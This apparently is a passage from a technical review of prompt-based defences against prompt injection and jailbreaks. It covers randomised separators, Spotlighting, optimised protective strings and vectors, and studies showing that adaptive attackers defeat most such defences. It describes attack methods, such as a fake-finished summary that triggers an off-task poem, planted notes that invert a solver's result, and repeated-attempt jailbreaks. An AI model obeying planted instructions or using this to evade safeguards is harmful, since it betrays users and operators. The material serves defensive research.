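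Attackers have time to work out a fixed delimiter. In *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025) propose Polymorphic Prompt Assembling, which picks a pair of separators at random from a list for each request and names them in the system prompt. The model gets the same signal as it would from ordinary delimiters, but must match the text to a description that keeps changing.

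Suppose the list has $n$ separators and the attacker knows all of them. Let $\bar{P}$ be the average chance that an attack works even when the attacker guesses the wrong one. If a correct guess always works, the chance of success is

$$P_w = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\bar{P}.$$

With 100 separators and $\bar{P}$ at 5%, the attacker's chance of success is 5.95%. With a million separators it is still about 5%, because a longer list makes guessing harder but doesn't lower $\bar{P}$. Hines and colleagues suggest generating a random marker each time, which almost eliminates correct guesses but also leaves $\bar{P}$ unchanged.

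To reduce $\bar{P}$, Wang and colleagues started with 100 separators, kept the best 20 and had a model write variations on them. Long separators made of plain keyboard symbols, with labels such as "BEGIN", worked best. Emoji separators never got $\bar{P}$ below 10%.

They then made 6,000 attempts against a summarising agent on each of four models. Success rates were 1.8% on GPT-3.5, 1.9% on GPT-4, 4.3% on DeepSeek-V3 and 8.2% on Llama 3.

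The instructions about the separators seem to matter at least as much as the separators. In another test on GPT-3.5, the researchers kept the same list of separators and tried five wordings of the system prompt, and attack success ranged from 21% to 95%. They used the best wording in the main test, where attack success on the same model was 1.8%. The attacks and the choice of separators differed between the tests, so the lower figure may be a poor guide to how well the defence would work against other attacks.

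Dorzhiev and Liu (2026), in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, address another weakness. A separator revealed in one answer could help an attacker if the application picks it again later, so their version generates a new pair of separators for every request. When the untrusted text contained an instruction to repeat the separators, the model always did so, but they were useless for any later request.

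On Llama 3.3 70B, the new separators reduced the success rate of one attack, which used disguised spelling and urgent language, from 88% to 38%. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rate fell only from 45% to 38%, which could be chance. The large drop on Llama may be due to the new separators' different length or labels. It probably isn't due to unpredictability, because the attack was a fixed text and the older system already chose its separators at random.

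Companies already recommend these methods to developers. Salesforce's *Use Random Sequence Enclosures and Prompt Sandwiching* advises putting new random markers around untrusted text in every prompt, and says developers can also repeat the instructions after that text.

### The objection that marks are only text

*Delimiters won't save you from prompt injection* (Willison, 2023) responds to a training course, presented in partnership with OpenAI, that recommended delimiters. Willison got past them with a passage that made the summary look finished and then asked for a poem about a panda, which the model wrote. Random delimiters would not have helped, because the passage didn't use any delimiters.

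He attributes this to the marks being in the same sequence of tokens as everything else. Unlike a parameterised query, a mark is only a request to treat a letter as data. The model has to understand the request and follow it, and an attacker can interfere with that in many ways.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a formal version of this objection. If a marking method never turns two different texts into the same one, the marked text still contains all the information in the original. So for any model that obeys an instruction in plain text, there could be another that obeys the same instruction when it is marked. Real models may not behave this way, but the security of Spotlighting depends on an assumption about the model that the layout of the prompt can't guarantee.

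Some tests assume that the model will ignore instructions between the markers. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) deletes any copies of the markers from job applicants' CVs, then puts the CVs between markers. It was tested on a simulated model, a program that looked for instructions only outside the markers, and none of the benchmark's attacks succeeded. This shows that the markers were in the right place, but not that a language model would ignore instructions between them.

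The reply to Willison is that a mark can lower the risk without being a real boundary. Hines and colleagues compare Spotlighting to old telephone networks, which sent control signals down the same wire as voices but at different frequencies. The different frequencies prevented accidental interference, but people who learned to imitate the signals could make free calls. Phone companies eventually moved the signals to a separate channel, but today's language models don't have one.

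A fall in attack success from over 50% to 3.1% is a large reduction in risk, and it takes very little to achieve. But about 3 in every 100 attacks would still work, which may be enough for a persistent attacker. Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, therefore overstate the protection when they describe Spotlighting as transforming untrusted content so that it "cannot present itself as authoritative instruction". Another approach, StruQ, retrains the model to follow only instructions outside the data section, so the defence doesn't rely on a written request alone.

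Even if the model always respected the marks, they would not specify how to use the text inside them. A model told to ignore instructions in marked text could ignore a request about which language to use and draft a reply to Montreal in the wrong one. Marks also don't make a false claim about a refund any less convincing.

### Why marking does little against jailbreaks

A jailbreak usually has no separate data to mark, because the attacker's text is the user's request. If the system prompt told a general assistant not to obey the user's message, the assistant would have nothing to do. The sandwich defence would make matters worse, because repeating the user's task would mean repeating the harmful request.

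Encoding the user's message could even make refusal less likely, given the gap in safety training that Wei and colleagues described.

Paraphrasing is the exception, and it began as a defence against jailbreaks. Some jailbreaks add a string of meaningless characters to a harmful request. A paraphrase drops the string but keeps the request, which the main model may then refuse. The paraphrasing model may also refuse to repeat the request, and so act as a filter.

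Marking can also help an application that has one fixed job, such as translation, and can treat whatever the user types as data. Wang and colleagues tested their separators in this setting, with the attacks in the user's own input.

### How Microsoft uses Spotlighting

*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* lists Spotlighting among the techniques that Microsoft uses internally and offers to customers. Microsoft calls it a "probabilistic" defence, meaning that it makes attacks less likely to succeed but may not stop them all. Microsoft does not say which products use which form of Spotlighting, or how well it works in them.

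Microsoft's description is also less strict than the advice in the research paper. It includes delimiters, though randomised ones, and gives ROT13, a simple letter-substitution code, as a possible encoding. Hines and colleagues warn against ROT13 because an attacker who knows it is in use can prepare text for it.

Microsoft combines Spotlighting with carefully written system prompts and with Prompt Shields, a filter trained on known injection techniques. It also uses what it calls deterministic defences, design choices that guarantee a particular attack will fail whatever the model does. For example, customers can restrict which files its Copilot assistant can use. Microsoft has also blocked some known ways of leaking data, such as getting the model to display an image whose web address contains the user's private information.

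For some remaining risks, Microsoft relies on the user's consent. Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to approve the text and send it. If the letter from Montreal contained a planted instruction and Copilot followed it in a draft, the customer could still notice before sending it.

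## Can optimisation find a better protective prompt than a person can write?

People wrote the warnings described so far, usually by trying a few versions and keeping the best. The wording can matter a lot, as Wang and colleagues found when they compared system prompts for their separators. A computer can try thousands of versions, so several research groups have used optimisation to find the protective text. They score each candidate by whether the model refuses harmful requests and still answers harmless ones, then search for the candidate that scores best.

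Optimisation can produce a protective prompt made of readable words or an odd string of tokens. It can also directly adjust the embeddings that represent tokens inside the model, which produces a set of vectors with no wording.

### What the search minimises

Let $p$ be the protective text, $H$ a set of harmful requests, $A$ a set of known attacks, and $a(x)$ the request $x$ after someone has applied attack $a$ to it. Let $r$ be a refusal. The aim is to find

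$$\min_{p}\ \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H}\ \max_{a \in A}\ \big[-\log P(r \mid p, a(x))\big].$$

The part in square brackets is the loss, which is zero if the model is certain to refuse and grows as refusal becomes less likely. For each request, the maximum selects the attack that works best against the current protective text, and the search changes the text to reduce that worst loss.

For example, suppose there are three attacks. With one protective text, the model refuses them 99%, 99% and 20% of the time. With another, it refuses each one 55% of the time. The first text has the lower average loss, 0.54 compared with 0.60. But an attacker who can choose will use the third attack, which succeeds 80% of the time against the first text and only 45% against the second. The worst-case losses are 1.61 and 0.60, so the second text is better under this objective.

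A text that made the model refuse everything would score perfectly, so some methods add a loss for harmless requests:

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{harmful}}(p) + \alpha\,L_{\text{harmless}}(p).$$

A larger $\alpha$ puts more weight on answering harmless requests. Either way, the search only covers attacks that someone has already put in $A$.

### Odd strings that transfer between models

In *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, Zhou, Li and Wang (2024) searched for a 20-token string to place after the user's message. At each step, the search used the model's weights to estimate which token replacements would make refusal more likely, tested a batch of them and kept the best. Every 50 steps, it also selected whichever of three kinds of jailbreak worked best against the current string. The search used 25 harmful requests, and its objective had no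 term for harmless ones.

The search requires access to a model's weights, but anyone can paste the finished string into another model's prompt. Zhou and colleagues found their string using Llama-2-7B and tested it on other models with JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests. It reduced the success rate of the strongest attack from 50% to 6% on GPT-4 and from 82% to 16% on Vicuna. It was much less effective against handwritten jailbreaks on Vicuna, reducing their success rate only from 79% to 70%. Paraphrasing the request reduced that rate to 15%.

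The gains were smaller on HarmBench, which covers more kinds of request and included four attacks, out of six, that the search had not used. Average attack success on GPT-4 fell from 19.2% to 15.7%. The new attacks only partly explain the smaller gains, because the search had trained against the attack whose success rate on GPT-4 had earlier fallen from 50% to 6%, yet on HarmBench that rate fell only from 33.8% to 31.2%. The search had probably fitted the string to the kinds of request it used as well as to the attacks, though differences in how the two benchmarks judge success may also have contributed.

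Zhou and colleagues also give a theorem about attacks not used in the search. They say, sensibly, that protection may weaken if these new attacks are stronger. But the formula as printed guarantees a *larger* benefit the more often the new attacks are stronger, so it can't support their explanation. *The Attacker Moves Second* later reported that adaptive attackers beat this defence.

The method in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) searches for 15 tokens to put before the user's message. It alternates between improving an attack string and improving the protective one. It also includes the loss for harmless requests, using 100 ordinary questions people had typed into Bing. The result is again an odd string, which Mo and colleagues call "mojibake", meaning garbled characters.

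On Vicuna-7B, the optimised string cut the average success rate of five attacks from 70.8% to 1.8%. Xie and colleagues' self-reminder had no effect on the same attacks, and sample refusals lowered the rate to 16.8%. On Llama-2-7B, which has had much more safety training, the self-reminder reduced the rate from 32.6% to 1.4%, so the optimised string could improve on it only slightly, reaching 0.8%.

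To protect closed models, Mo and colleagues ran the search on two versions of Vicuna together. The resulting string reduced average attack success on GPT-4 from 15.2% to 0.8%, while the self-reminder reduced it to 4.2%. The attackers in these tests did not know the string.

### What a safety prompt does inside a model

These searches treat the model as a device that turns a prompt into a probability of refusal. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, looked at why safety prompts work. A safety prompt might help the model recognise harmful requests, or the model might already recognise them and the prompt might only make it more willing to refuse.

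They collected 100 harmful and 100 harmless "how to" questions of similar length that used the same verbs, such as how to dispose of evidence after a crime and how to dispose of recycling. They gave these to eight open chat models, with and without three handwritten safety prompts, and recorded each model's internal state at the last token before each answer.

Even without a safety prompt, a straight line through a two-dimensional summary of these states separated most of the harmful questions from the harmless ones. Adding a safety prompt moved both groups in roughly the same direction, towards refusal, and did not noticeably improve the separation.

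A simplified version of their model shows the consequence. Give each request a refusal score $s$, and let the probability of refusal be

$$P(\text{refuse}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

Suppose a harmful request scores 1 and a harmless one scores −3, and a safety prompt adds 2 to both, leaving the gap between them at 4. The chance of refusing the harmful request rises from 73% to 95%, but the chance of refusing the harmless one also rises, from 5% to 27%.

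Llama-2's official safety prompt cut the share of harmful questions that Orca-2 answered from 54% to 2%. Llama-2 itself already refused all the harmful questions without a safety prompt, so the prompt could not reduce harmful answers any further, and the model's refusals of harmless questions rose from 4% to 21%.

This fits the evidence that many jailbroken models detect harm without refusing. But Zheng and colleagues studied plain requests to fairly small models. Some jailbreaks also weaken the model's internal signal for harm, and a general push towards refusal would not restore that signal.

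Directed Representation Optimization (DRO) starts with a written safety prompt, converts it to embeddings and adjusts them to move the model's internal state towards refusal for harmful requests and away from it for harmless ones. Another term in the loss discourages other changes to that state. Without that term, answers to ordinary requests got noticeably worse.

On average across the eight models, DRO reduced the share of harmful requests answered on one benchmark from 10.3% with the written prompt to 1.4%. Refusals of harmless questions also fell, from 7.1% to 2.0%. One type of automated jailbreak succeeded 54.1% of the time with no safety prompt, 13.3% with the written one and 3.1% with DRO.

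Replacing each optimised vector with the closest token in the model's vocabulary recovered the original written prompt exactly in 18 of 24 cases, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from better words. This means a developer can't copy the improved prompt into a chat box, and needs a model that accepts vectors as input.

### Five vectors against prompt injection

Making a model more likely to refuse in general helps little against prompt injection, because the model should still carry on with the user's task. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) optimised five vectors to defend against these attacks. The model's provider would train them once and release them as special tokens, which developers could put before the prompt when security matters and leave out otherwise.

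If $t$ stands for the five vectors, $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for the right answer, training minimises

$$-\log P(y \mid t, x).$$

Half of the 51,000 training prompts contain an injection, and $y$ is the same model's answer to the prompt without any injection. This loss averages over two known types of attack, with no search for the worst case. The model's weights stay fixed, and training takes an hour on four graphics processors.

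The researchers used four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to compare the vectors with written defences and with retraining. The averages below come from Zverev and colleagues' SEP questions, here with stronger attack wording, and from a test of tool-calling agents.

| Defence | Attack success, SEP | Attack success, agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 26.6% |
| Written reminder | 73.6% | 33.3% |
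| Sandwich | 64.3% | 12.8% |
| Readable prompt found by search | 49.1% | 16.4% |
| DefensiveTokens | 4.3% | 5.2% |
| Full retraining (StruQ) | 1.2% | 0.6% |

The vectors came much closer to matching retraining than any written defence did. But attack strings optimised with full knowledge of the defence still succeeded 48.8% of the time on average, down from 95.2%. Chen and colleagues offer the vectors as a defence only against prompt injection, not jailbreaks. The scores also do not measure fidelity.

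The researchers think the optimised vectors succeeded because vectors can occupy a much larger space than text can. On one model, the vectors were more than a hundred times as large as the average embedding of a real token, so probably no text could have the same effect. When the researchers trained the vectors to go at the end of the prompt instead of the start, no attacks succeeded, but the model's answers to ordinary requests became far worse.

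### Can the result be readable?

The readable prompt in that table came from TextGrad, a method in which one language model criticises and rewrites a prompt for another. TextGrad needs no access to the target model's weights. On Llama-3-8B, the prompt cut attack success on SEP from 79.1% to 3.5%, but it made the answers much worse, and a judge preferred them to the undefended model's answers only 1.1% of the time. On Qwen2.5-7B, it gave no protection. The comparison slightly favours the vectors, because they were trained on 51,000 prompts and TextGrad used at most 1,200.

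Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *The Safety Operator*, compared the different forms more evenly. They measured how strongly a safety instruction acts on a request. If $u$ is the internal state just before the answer without the instruction, and $v$ is the state with it, the strength is

$$\lambda = \frac{v \cdot u}{u \cdot u}.$$

$\lambda$ is 1 if the instruction changes nothing. Their search raises $\lambda$ for harmful requests and keeps it near 1 for harmless ones, whatever form the protective text takes. They ran it on Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, and also retested DRO with an adjustable weight on harmless requests. The table shows the leading candidate for each form.

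| Protective text | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5% | 11.6% |
| Written instruction | 13.8% | 19.6% |
| Written instruction plus readable words | 10.9% | 18.8% |
| Written instruction plus odd string | 11.0% | 16.0% |
| Vectors | 10.0% | 15.6% |
| DRO vectors | 8.9% | 10.7% |

The first two rows show the trade-off that Zheng and colleagues described. Optimisation improved both figures modestly, though the drop in false refusals for the readable words could be due to chance. The figures are also somewhat too favourable, because the researchers tested many candidates and picked these afterwards.

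Even when an optimised prompt is readable, a person may not be able to see why its words work. The additions that optimisation found for a longer safety instruction included "The goal must only!" and "The request itself warrants immediate!", which are no easier to review than an odd string.

Other projects have a language model rewrite the prompt, which should produce more sensible text. *PSM* (2025) uses one to search for a short addition that stops a model from revealing its system prompt. In *SafeEvolve* (2026), a language model revises an agent's safety prompt using records of the agent's failures and successful recoveries. The revising model is instructed to avoid broad refusal, and to state how much usefulness it expects the agent to lose and how to undo the change. Developers can at least read and question such a revision before using it.

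### How well the gains carry over

Dherin and colleagues found several cases in which a search fitted its examples too closely. On a benchmark of harmless requests that contain alarming words, the model refused 44.1% with the written instruction, 41.0% with the odd strings and a median of 52.9% with the optimised vectors, although the same vectors had reduced false refusals on the original test.

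Longer instructions made the problem worse. The researchers optimised odd strings to place after an instruction of about 380 tokens, then selected 18 that seemed to reduce false refusals without weakening safety. On new requests, 15 of the 18 made the model answer more harmful requests than it did with the original instruction alone.

In *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) retested the jailbreak defences on five open models. The table gives average attack success over nine types of attack, including plain harmful requests.

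| Model | No defence | Prompt Adversarial Tuning | Robust Prompt Optimization | DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 6.8% | 5.7% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Llama-2 7B | 9.6% | 8.7% | 3.5% | 6.1% |
| Vicuna 13B | 35.4% | 21.3% | 3.0% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 59.5% | 62.1% | 58.0% | 40.1% |
| OpenChat 7B | 71.2% | 69.3% | 71.4% | 62.9% |

The odd strings barely protected the two weakest models. Zhou and colleagues had suggested that their string works by strengthening a model's existing tendency to refuse, which would explain why it fails when that tendency is weak. The apparent exception is the 3.0% on Vicuna, where the string made the model refuse nearly everything. It answered only 11.8% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, compared with 90.9% without the string.

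These results are much worse than the original ones, but Obidov and colleagues were comparing rival methods with their own. Different training examples or strings could explain part of the gap. Still, a developer should not expect the original figures to hold on another model without testing them there.

Their method, DDPO, makes a new vector for each request. It reads the model's internal state at a layer where harmful and harmless requests look most different, passes that state through a small trained network and inserts the resulting vector into the next layer. Attack success fell to between 0.4% and 1.4% on the five models, which still answered at least 93% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful. When the researchers used one fixed vector at the same layer, attacks on OpenChat succeeded 79.3% of the time, compared with 1.0% for DDPO. DDPO therefore seems to work because it adjusts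 the vector to each request.

But DDPO is no longer a prompt-based defence in the sense used here, because it adds no text and whoever runs the model has to change the computation between its layers. It works more like a harm detector built into the model, and the tests don't show how it would perform against an attacker who tries to fool that detector.

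## Do prompt-based defences hold against an attacker who adapts?

Most of the figures so far for prompt-based defences come from static tests, which use a fixed list of attacks. A real attacker can read about the defence, see how the model responds and write new attacks.

### Why a fixed list of attacks can mislead

Suppose a developer tests a new warning against 100 known attacks and it stops 99. The static attack success rate is 1%, but an attacker who finds the one that still works can use it every time and will nearly always succeed.

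If $S(a,d)$ is the chance that attack $a$ succeeds against defence $d$, a static test with a list of attacks $A$ usually reports the average

$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} S(a,d).$$

What matters to a determined attacker is the best attack available,

$$\max_{a \in R} S(a,d),$$

where $R$ contains every attack the attacker could find. $R$ is much larger than $A$, and it includes attacks that nobody has written yet.

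Security researchers judge a defence by how well it holds against an attacker who adapts to it. They also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a principle the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883. For a prompt-based defence, this means assuming that the attacker knows the wording of the warning or the kind of marks around the data.

Old lists of harmful prompts can also make a defence look effective when it has done nothing. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, set aside two well-known lists for this reason. The prompts in them succeeded only 0.7% and 2.2% of the time against models with no added defence, so any defence would have scored almost perfectly.

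A failed attack proves very little about whether a defence is robust. *RAISED* tested its defence with an automated adaptive attack, but the attack got no useful feedback and so could not improve. The paper does not count this result as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to static attacks.

### Breaking twelve published defences

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations published *The Attacker Moves Second*, which tests 12 defences using automated attacks adapted to each one. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

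AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and the sandwich defence, but an adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Robust Prompt Optimization, which adds an optimised string to the prompt, did no better.

| Defence | Type | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompt | Above 95% |
| Sandwich | Prompt | Above 95% |
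| Robust Prompt Optimization | Prompt | 96% and 98%, with two methods |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden check | Above 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Hidden check | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

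Retraining and filters therefore failed too, even though Meta SecAlign, for example, had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo's static attacks. The last two defences use a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. One of them, MELON, runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if it makes the same tool calls. Keeping the check secret helped only a little, since the attack succeeded 76% of the time even when the attacker didn't know about it.

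People did at least as well as the automated attacks. The competition's participants beat every challenge, making 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against the sandwich defence. The researchers also ran their automated attack on a subset of the challenges, where it succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time.

This table can't reliably rank the defences because the tasks and measures of success differ. The researchers followed each defence's original test where they could, and they warn that the figures are not necessarily comparable. PIGuard's 71%, for example, does not show that it is a better choice than Spotlighting.

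The results also don't show how hard each defence is to break. The researchers deliberately gave the attacker a lot of computing power to test whether a defence could withstand a strong attack. For the filters, the automated attacker could even see the filter's confidence that each attempt was an attack. A defence that fails under these conditions might still make attacks slower or more expensive.

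Attack success rates can differ considerably with a weaker attacker or a different model. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also compares static and adaptive attacks on AgentDojo, using the small model Qwen3-4B. Static attacks again had low success rates against PIGuard, MELON and Meta SecAlign, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time. In both studies, static tests made these defences look much safer than they were.

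Perhaps more important than the percentages, the researchers saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with prompt-based defences and those that worked without them. The added text seems to have blocked particular known attacks but no general method of attack.

### One attempt against ten

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, the adaptive attackers could revise their attacks and try many times, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Bayoumi and colleagues studied the effects of revising and retrying separately, using jailbreaks on the small open models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

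The tests used 300 harmful behaviours from HarmBench. In the static test, each model got one fixed prompt per behaviour. In the adaptive test, another language model wrote the prompts and had up to ten attempts at each behaviour. This attacking model received the replies but no information about which defence was in place.

The researchers tested the self-reminder, which adds a safety warning, and Spotlighting, which in this study put markers around the user's whole message. They also built a layered defence that combines both and then has the same model review its answer in a fresh prompt. If the review finds the answer harmful, the application replaces it with a refusal. This last step is a filter, so the layered defence is only partly prompt-based.

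| Model and defence | One attempt | Ten attempts | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, none | 34.0% | 74.3% | 9.6% |
| Qwen, self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen, Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 12.4% |
| Qwen, layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 19.6% |
| Llama, none | 21.7% | 47.7% | 8.0% |
| Llama, self-reminder | 8.0% | 16.3% | 22.8% |
| Llama, Spotlighting | 7.0% | 31.3% | 13.6% |
| Llama, layered | 4.0% | 11.7% | 25.6% |

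The first two columns give the share of behaviours for which the attacker succeeded. The last column gives the share of 250 harmless requests that the model refused. These requests were written to sound harmful, so the refusal rate in ordinary use would be much lower.

Giving the attacker ten attempts raised the success rate against every defence, but also against the undefended models. On Qwen, Spotlighting lowered the attack success rate by 13.7 percentage points in the static test and 17.6 in the adaptive one, but the share of successful attacks it prevented fell from 40% to 24%. On Llama, the self-reminder prevented 63% of successful attacks with one attempt and 66% with ten. The defences still helped against the adaptive attacker, but they left far more risk than the static test suggested.

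Bayoumi and colleagues say that the static test ranked two defences, Spotlighting and the self-reminder, in the wrong order on Llama. But the two defences differed by only 1 point on that test, which could easily be chance. With ten attempts, Spotlighting let through almost twice as many attacks as the self-reminder, so it would be more accurate to say that the static test missed a large difference.

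They suggest that an attacker can argue a model out of treating a message as data, while a plain safety reminder gives the attacker less to argue against. The self-reminder may also have resisted more attacks on Llama partly by making the model readier to refuse in general. With the self-reminder, Llama refused 22.8% of the harmless requests, compared with 13.6% with Spotlighting (last column of the table). On Qwen, where the self-reminder hardly increased false refusals, it resisted attacks no better than Spotlighting.

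Most of the layered defence's advantage came from the review. Without it, the static attack success rate on Qwen would have been 18.3%, close to the 20.3% for Spotlighting alone. Adding a second warning helped little, probably because both warnings depend on the model following an added instruction. In the adaptive test on Qwen, 73% of the behaviours that got past Spotlighting also got past the self-reminder.

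An earlier version of the layered defence added protection only to prompts that a classifier flagged as risky, to avoid bothering harmless users. The classifier labelled 116 of the 300 harmful prompts safe, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks on that version. Bayoumi and colleagues removed the classifier and applied the protection to every request.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

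If each attempt against Spotlighting on Qwen had an independent 20.3% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed against

$$1-(1-0.203)^{10} \approx 90\%$$

of the behaviours. The measured figure was 56.7%. This suggests that the behaviours differ in difficulty, so many of the later attempts were spent on those that the model was very good at refusing.

Let $p_i$ be the chance that one attempt succeeds for behaviour $i$. If there are $n$ behaviours and the attempts at each are independent, the expected share that fall within $k$ attempts is

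$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big].$$

For example, suppose each attempt has a 36% chance of success on 57% of behaviours and no chance on the other 43%. One attempt would succeed about 20.5% of the time, and ten attempts would succeed at least once on about 56% of behaviours. Both figures are close to those measured. With this mixture, further attempts would add almost nothing.

The real behaviours probably don't divide so neatly. Ten attempts are too few to distinguish a behaviour that never falls from one that falls 1% of the time, but an attacker with hundreds of attempts would probably succeed against the second kind. Attempts may also fail together, for instance if the attacker keeps varying the same bad idea. Bayoumi and colleagues therefore treat their rates as lower bounds on what a more persistent attacker could achieve.

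They also tested how much the replies helped the attacker. On a random sample of 100 behaviours, they told the attacker that each attempt had failed but hid Qwen's replies. Without a defence, the attacker succeeded against 70 behaviours, compared with 72 when it could read the replies and 33 in the static test. With the layered defence, it succeeded against 41 when the replies were hidden, 48 when it could read them and 11 in the static test.

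Most of the increase on Qwen therefore came from trying again. The gains from reading the replies, 2 and 7 behaviours, could be due to chance. The attacker was a small model, Mistral 7B, that saw only the first 500 characters of each reply, so a stronger attacker might learn more. But making refusals less informative would probably not have helped much here.

Chance also affected the results. When the researchers repeated the full attack on the same 100 behaviours, about a quarter of the individual outcomes changed, although the totals stayed at 72 and 48. The same attack may therefore fail to elicit a behaviour in one round of testing and succeed in the next.

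Attacks on the newest models still succeed more often when the attacker can make more attempts. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon was both the strongest attacker and the model most robust to prompt injection among those tested. As a target, it resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66% when the attacker used the full budget.

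### Attacks written for a known warning

An attacker can also adapt without repeated attempts, by learning what the system prompt says and planning for it. Huang and Deng (2026) tested this in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, using a system in which a language model reports the result of a logic solver, a program that can decide with certainty whether a set of conditions can all be true together.

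For example, an engineer might want to know whether two conflicting traffic lights can ever be green at the same time. The solver gives a correct answer, and a second program checks it. A language model then explains the result to the engineer. Nothing checks this last step, which Huang and Deng call narration. If an attacker has placed a misleading note beside the result or inside the formula, the model may give the engineer the opposite of the solver's answer.

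Across five open models and four planted texts, the user got the wrong answer in 61% of trials. Huang and Deng then hardened the system prompt to say that the formula and notes are untrusted, that the solver's result is authoritative, and that the model should ignore any instructions in the untrusted text. This reduced the attack success rate to 14%.

They also wrote two notes specifically to counter the hardened prompt. One succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 64% without the hardened prompt, and the other succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 75%. The hardened prompt eliminated about 77% of successes for the original attacks, 33% for the first adapted note and 71% for the second.

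Knowing the defence gave the attacker a clear advantage in one case but made little difference in the other. But Huang and Deng did not revise their notes after seeing the models' answers, and an attacker who kept revising might have done better than 43%.

The warning's effect also varied between models. Against the original attacks, it reduced the success rate from 28% to 1% on Qwen-2.5-14B, from 54% to 24% on Llama-3.1-8B, and from 91% to 26% on gpt-oss-20B.

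One of the most effective original notes made a false statement and contained no command. It succeeded 71% of the time without the warning and 18% with it. A rule against following instructions in untrusted text does not directly cover false statements, but the hardened prompt also told the model which source to believe.

In more than half of the successful attacks, both with and without the warning, the model repeated the solver's result correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion. A monitor that only checked whether the model had quoted the result accurately would have missed these cases. In this system, the right conclusion follows mechanically from the solver's result, so the application can prevent the attack from changing it by printing it without using the model. Most tasks that people give to language models can't be handled this way.

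### What a preset prompt can and cannot change

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove that, under certain assumptions, a longer protective prompt can make an attacker write more but cannot prevent the attack.

Like Wei, Wang and colleagues in their account of sample refusals, they treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved and a well-behaved component,

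$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+,$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on the bad component before the model reads anything. Text that is more typical of one component shifts the weight towards it.

Suppose each sentence of the protective prompt lowers the log odds of the bad component by at most $\beta'$ on average, and each sentence of the attack raises them by at least $\beta$. After $m$ protective sentences and $n$ attacking ones, the log odds are at least roughly

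$$\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} - \beta' m + \beta n.$$

The bad component then dominates once

$$n > \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} + \frac{\beta'}{\beta}m.$$

The full theorem has further terms, including one that grows with $\sqrt{m}$, because real sentences vary around these averages. Its main result is that a long enough attack can overcome any protective prompt, and the length guaranteed to be enough grows roughly in proportion to the length of the prompt.

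Wolf and colleagues estimated these quantities for one type of behaviour on Llama 2 13B. The first term was about 3 sentences and $\beta'/\beta$ was 1.5, so a protective prompt of four sentences would raise the guaranteed length from about 3 sentences to 9. The guaranteed length is an upper limit, and the attacker may need fewer sentences. In their experiment, Llama's default protective prompt delayed the change in behaviour by only about one sentence.

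A preset prompt can therefore force an attacker to write a longer attack, which may not fit if the application limits the length of user input. But the prompt can't reduce $\alpha$ to zero, and a length limit is of little use in an application that has to read long documents. In a conversation, the model's own refusals act as extra protective text, so an attacker may need to write more in total than in a single message.

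The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The bad component must keep behaving badly after *every* possible prompt, including the protective one. This comes close to assuming that no prompt can correct some part of the model. The two components must also remain different enough for each added sentence of the attack to shift the odds.

The theorem applies only when the protective prompt is typical text from the well-behaved component, so it doesn't directly cover an optimised string or set of vectors. It also assumes the attacker can use any string, including role markers that an application might remove. The measured behaviour was a tendency to produce certain kinds of statement, such as disagreeable ones, which is quite different from giving accurate instructions for a weapon or obeying a planted instruction.

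Given these assumptions, the theorem is more useful for explaining why longer warnings may not be enough than for predicting how a particular product will behave. The conference slides for *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* suggest that "post-hoc prompting" might remedy the weakness, along with changes to the model's computation. The theorem does not cover protective text placed after the attacker's. Both the sandwich defence and Robust Prompt Optimization put their text there, but adaptive attackers beat both more than 95% of the time.

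### Are real attackers this persistent?

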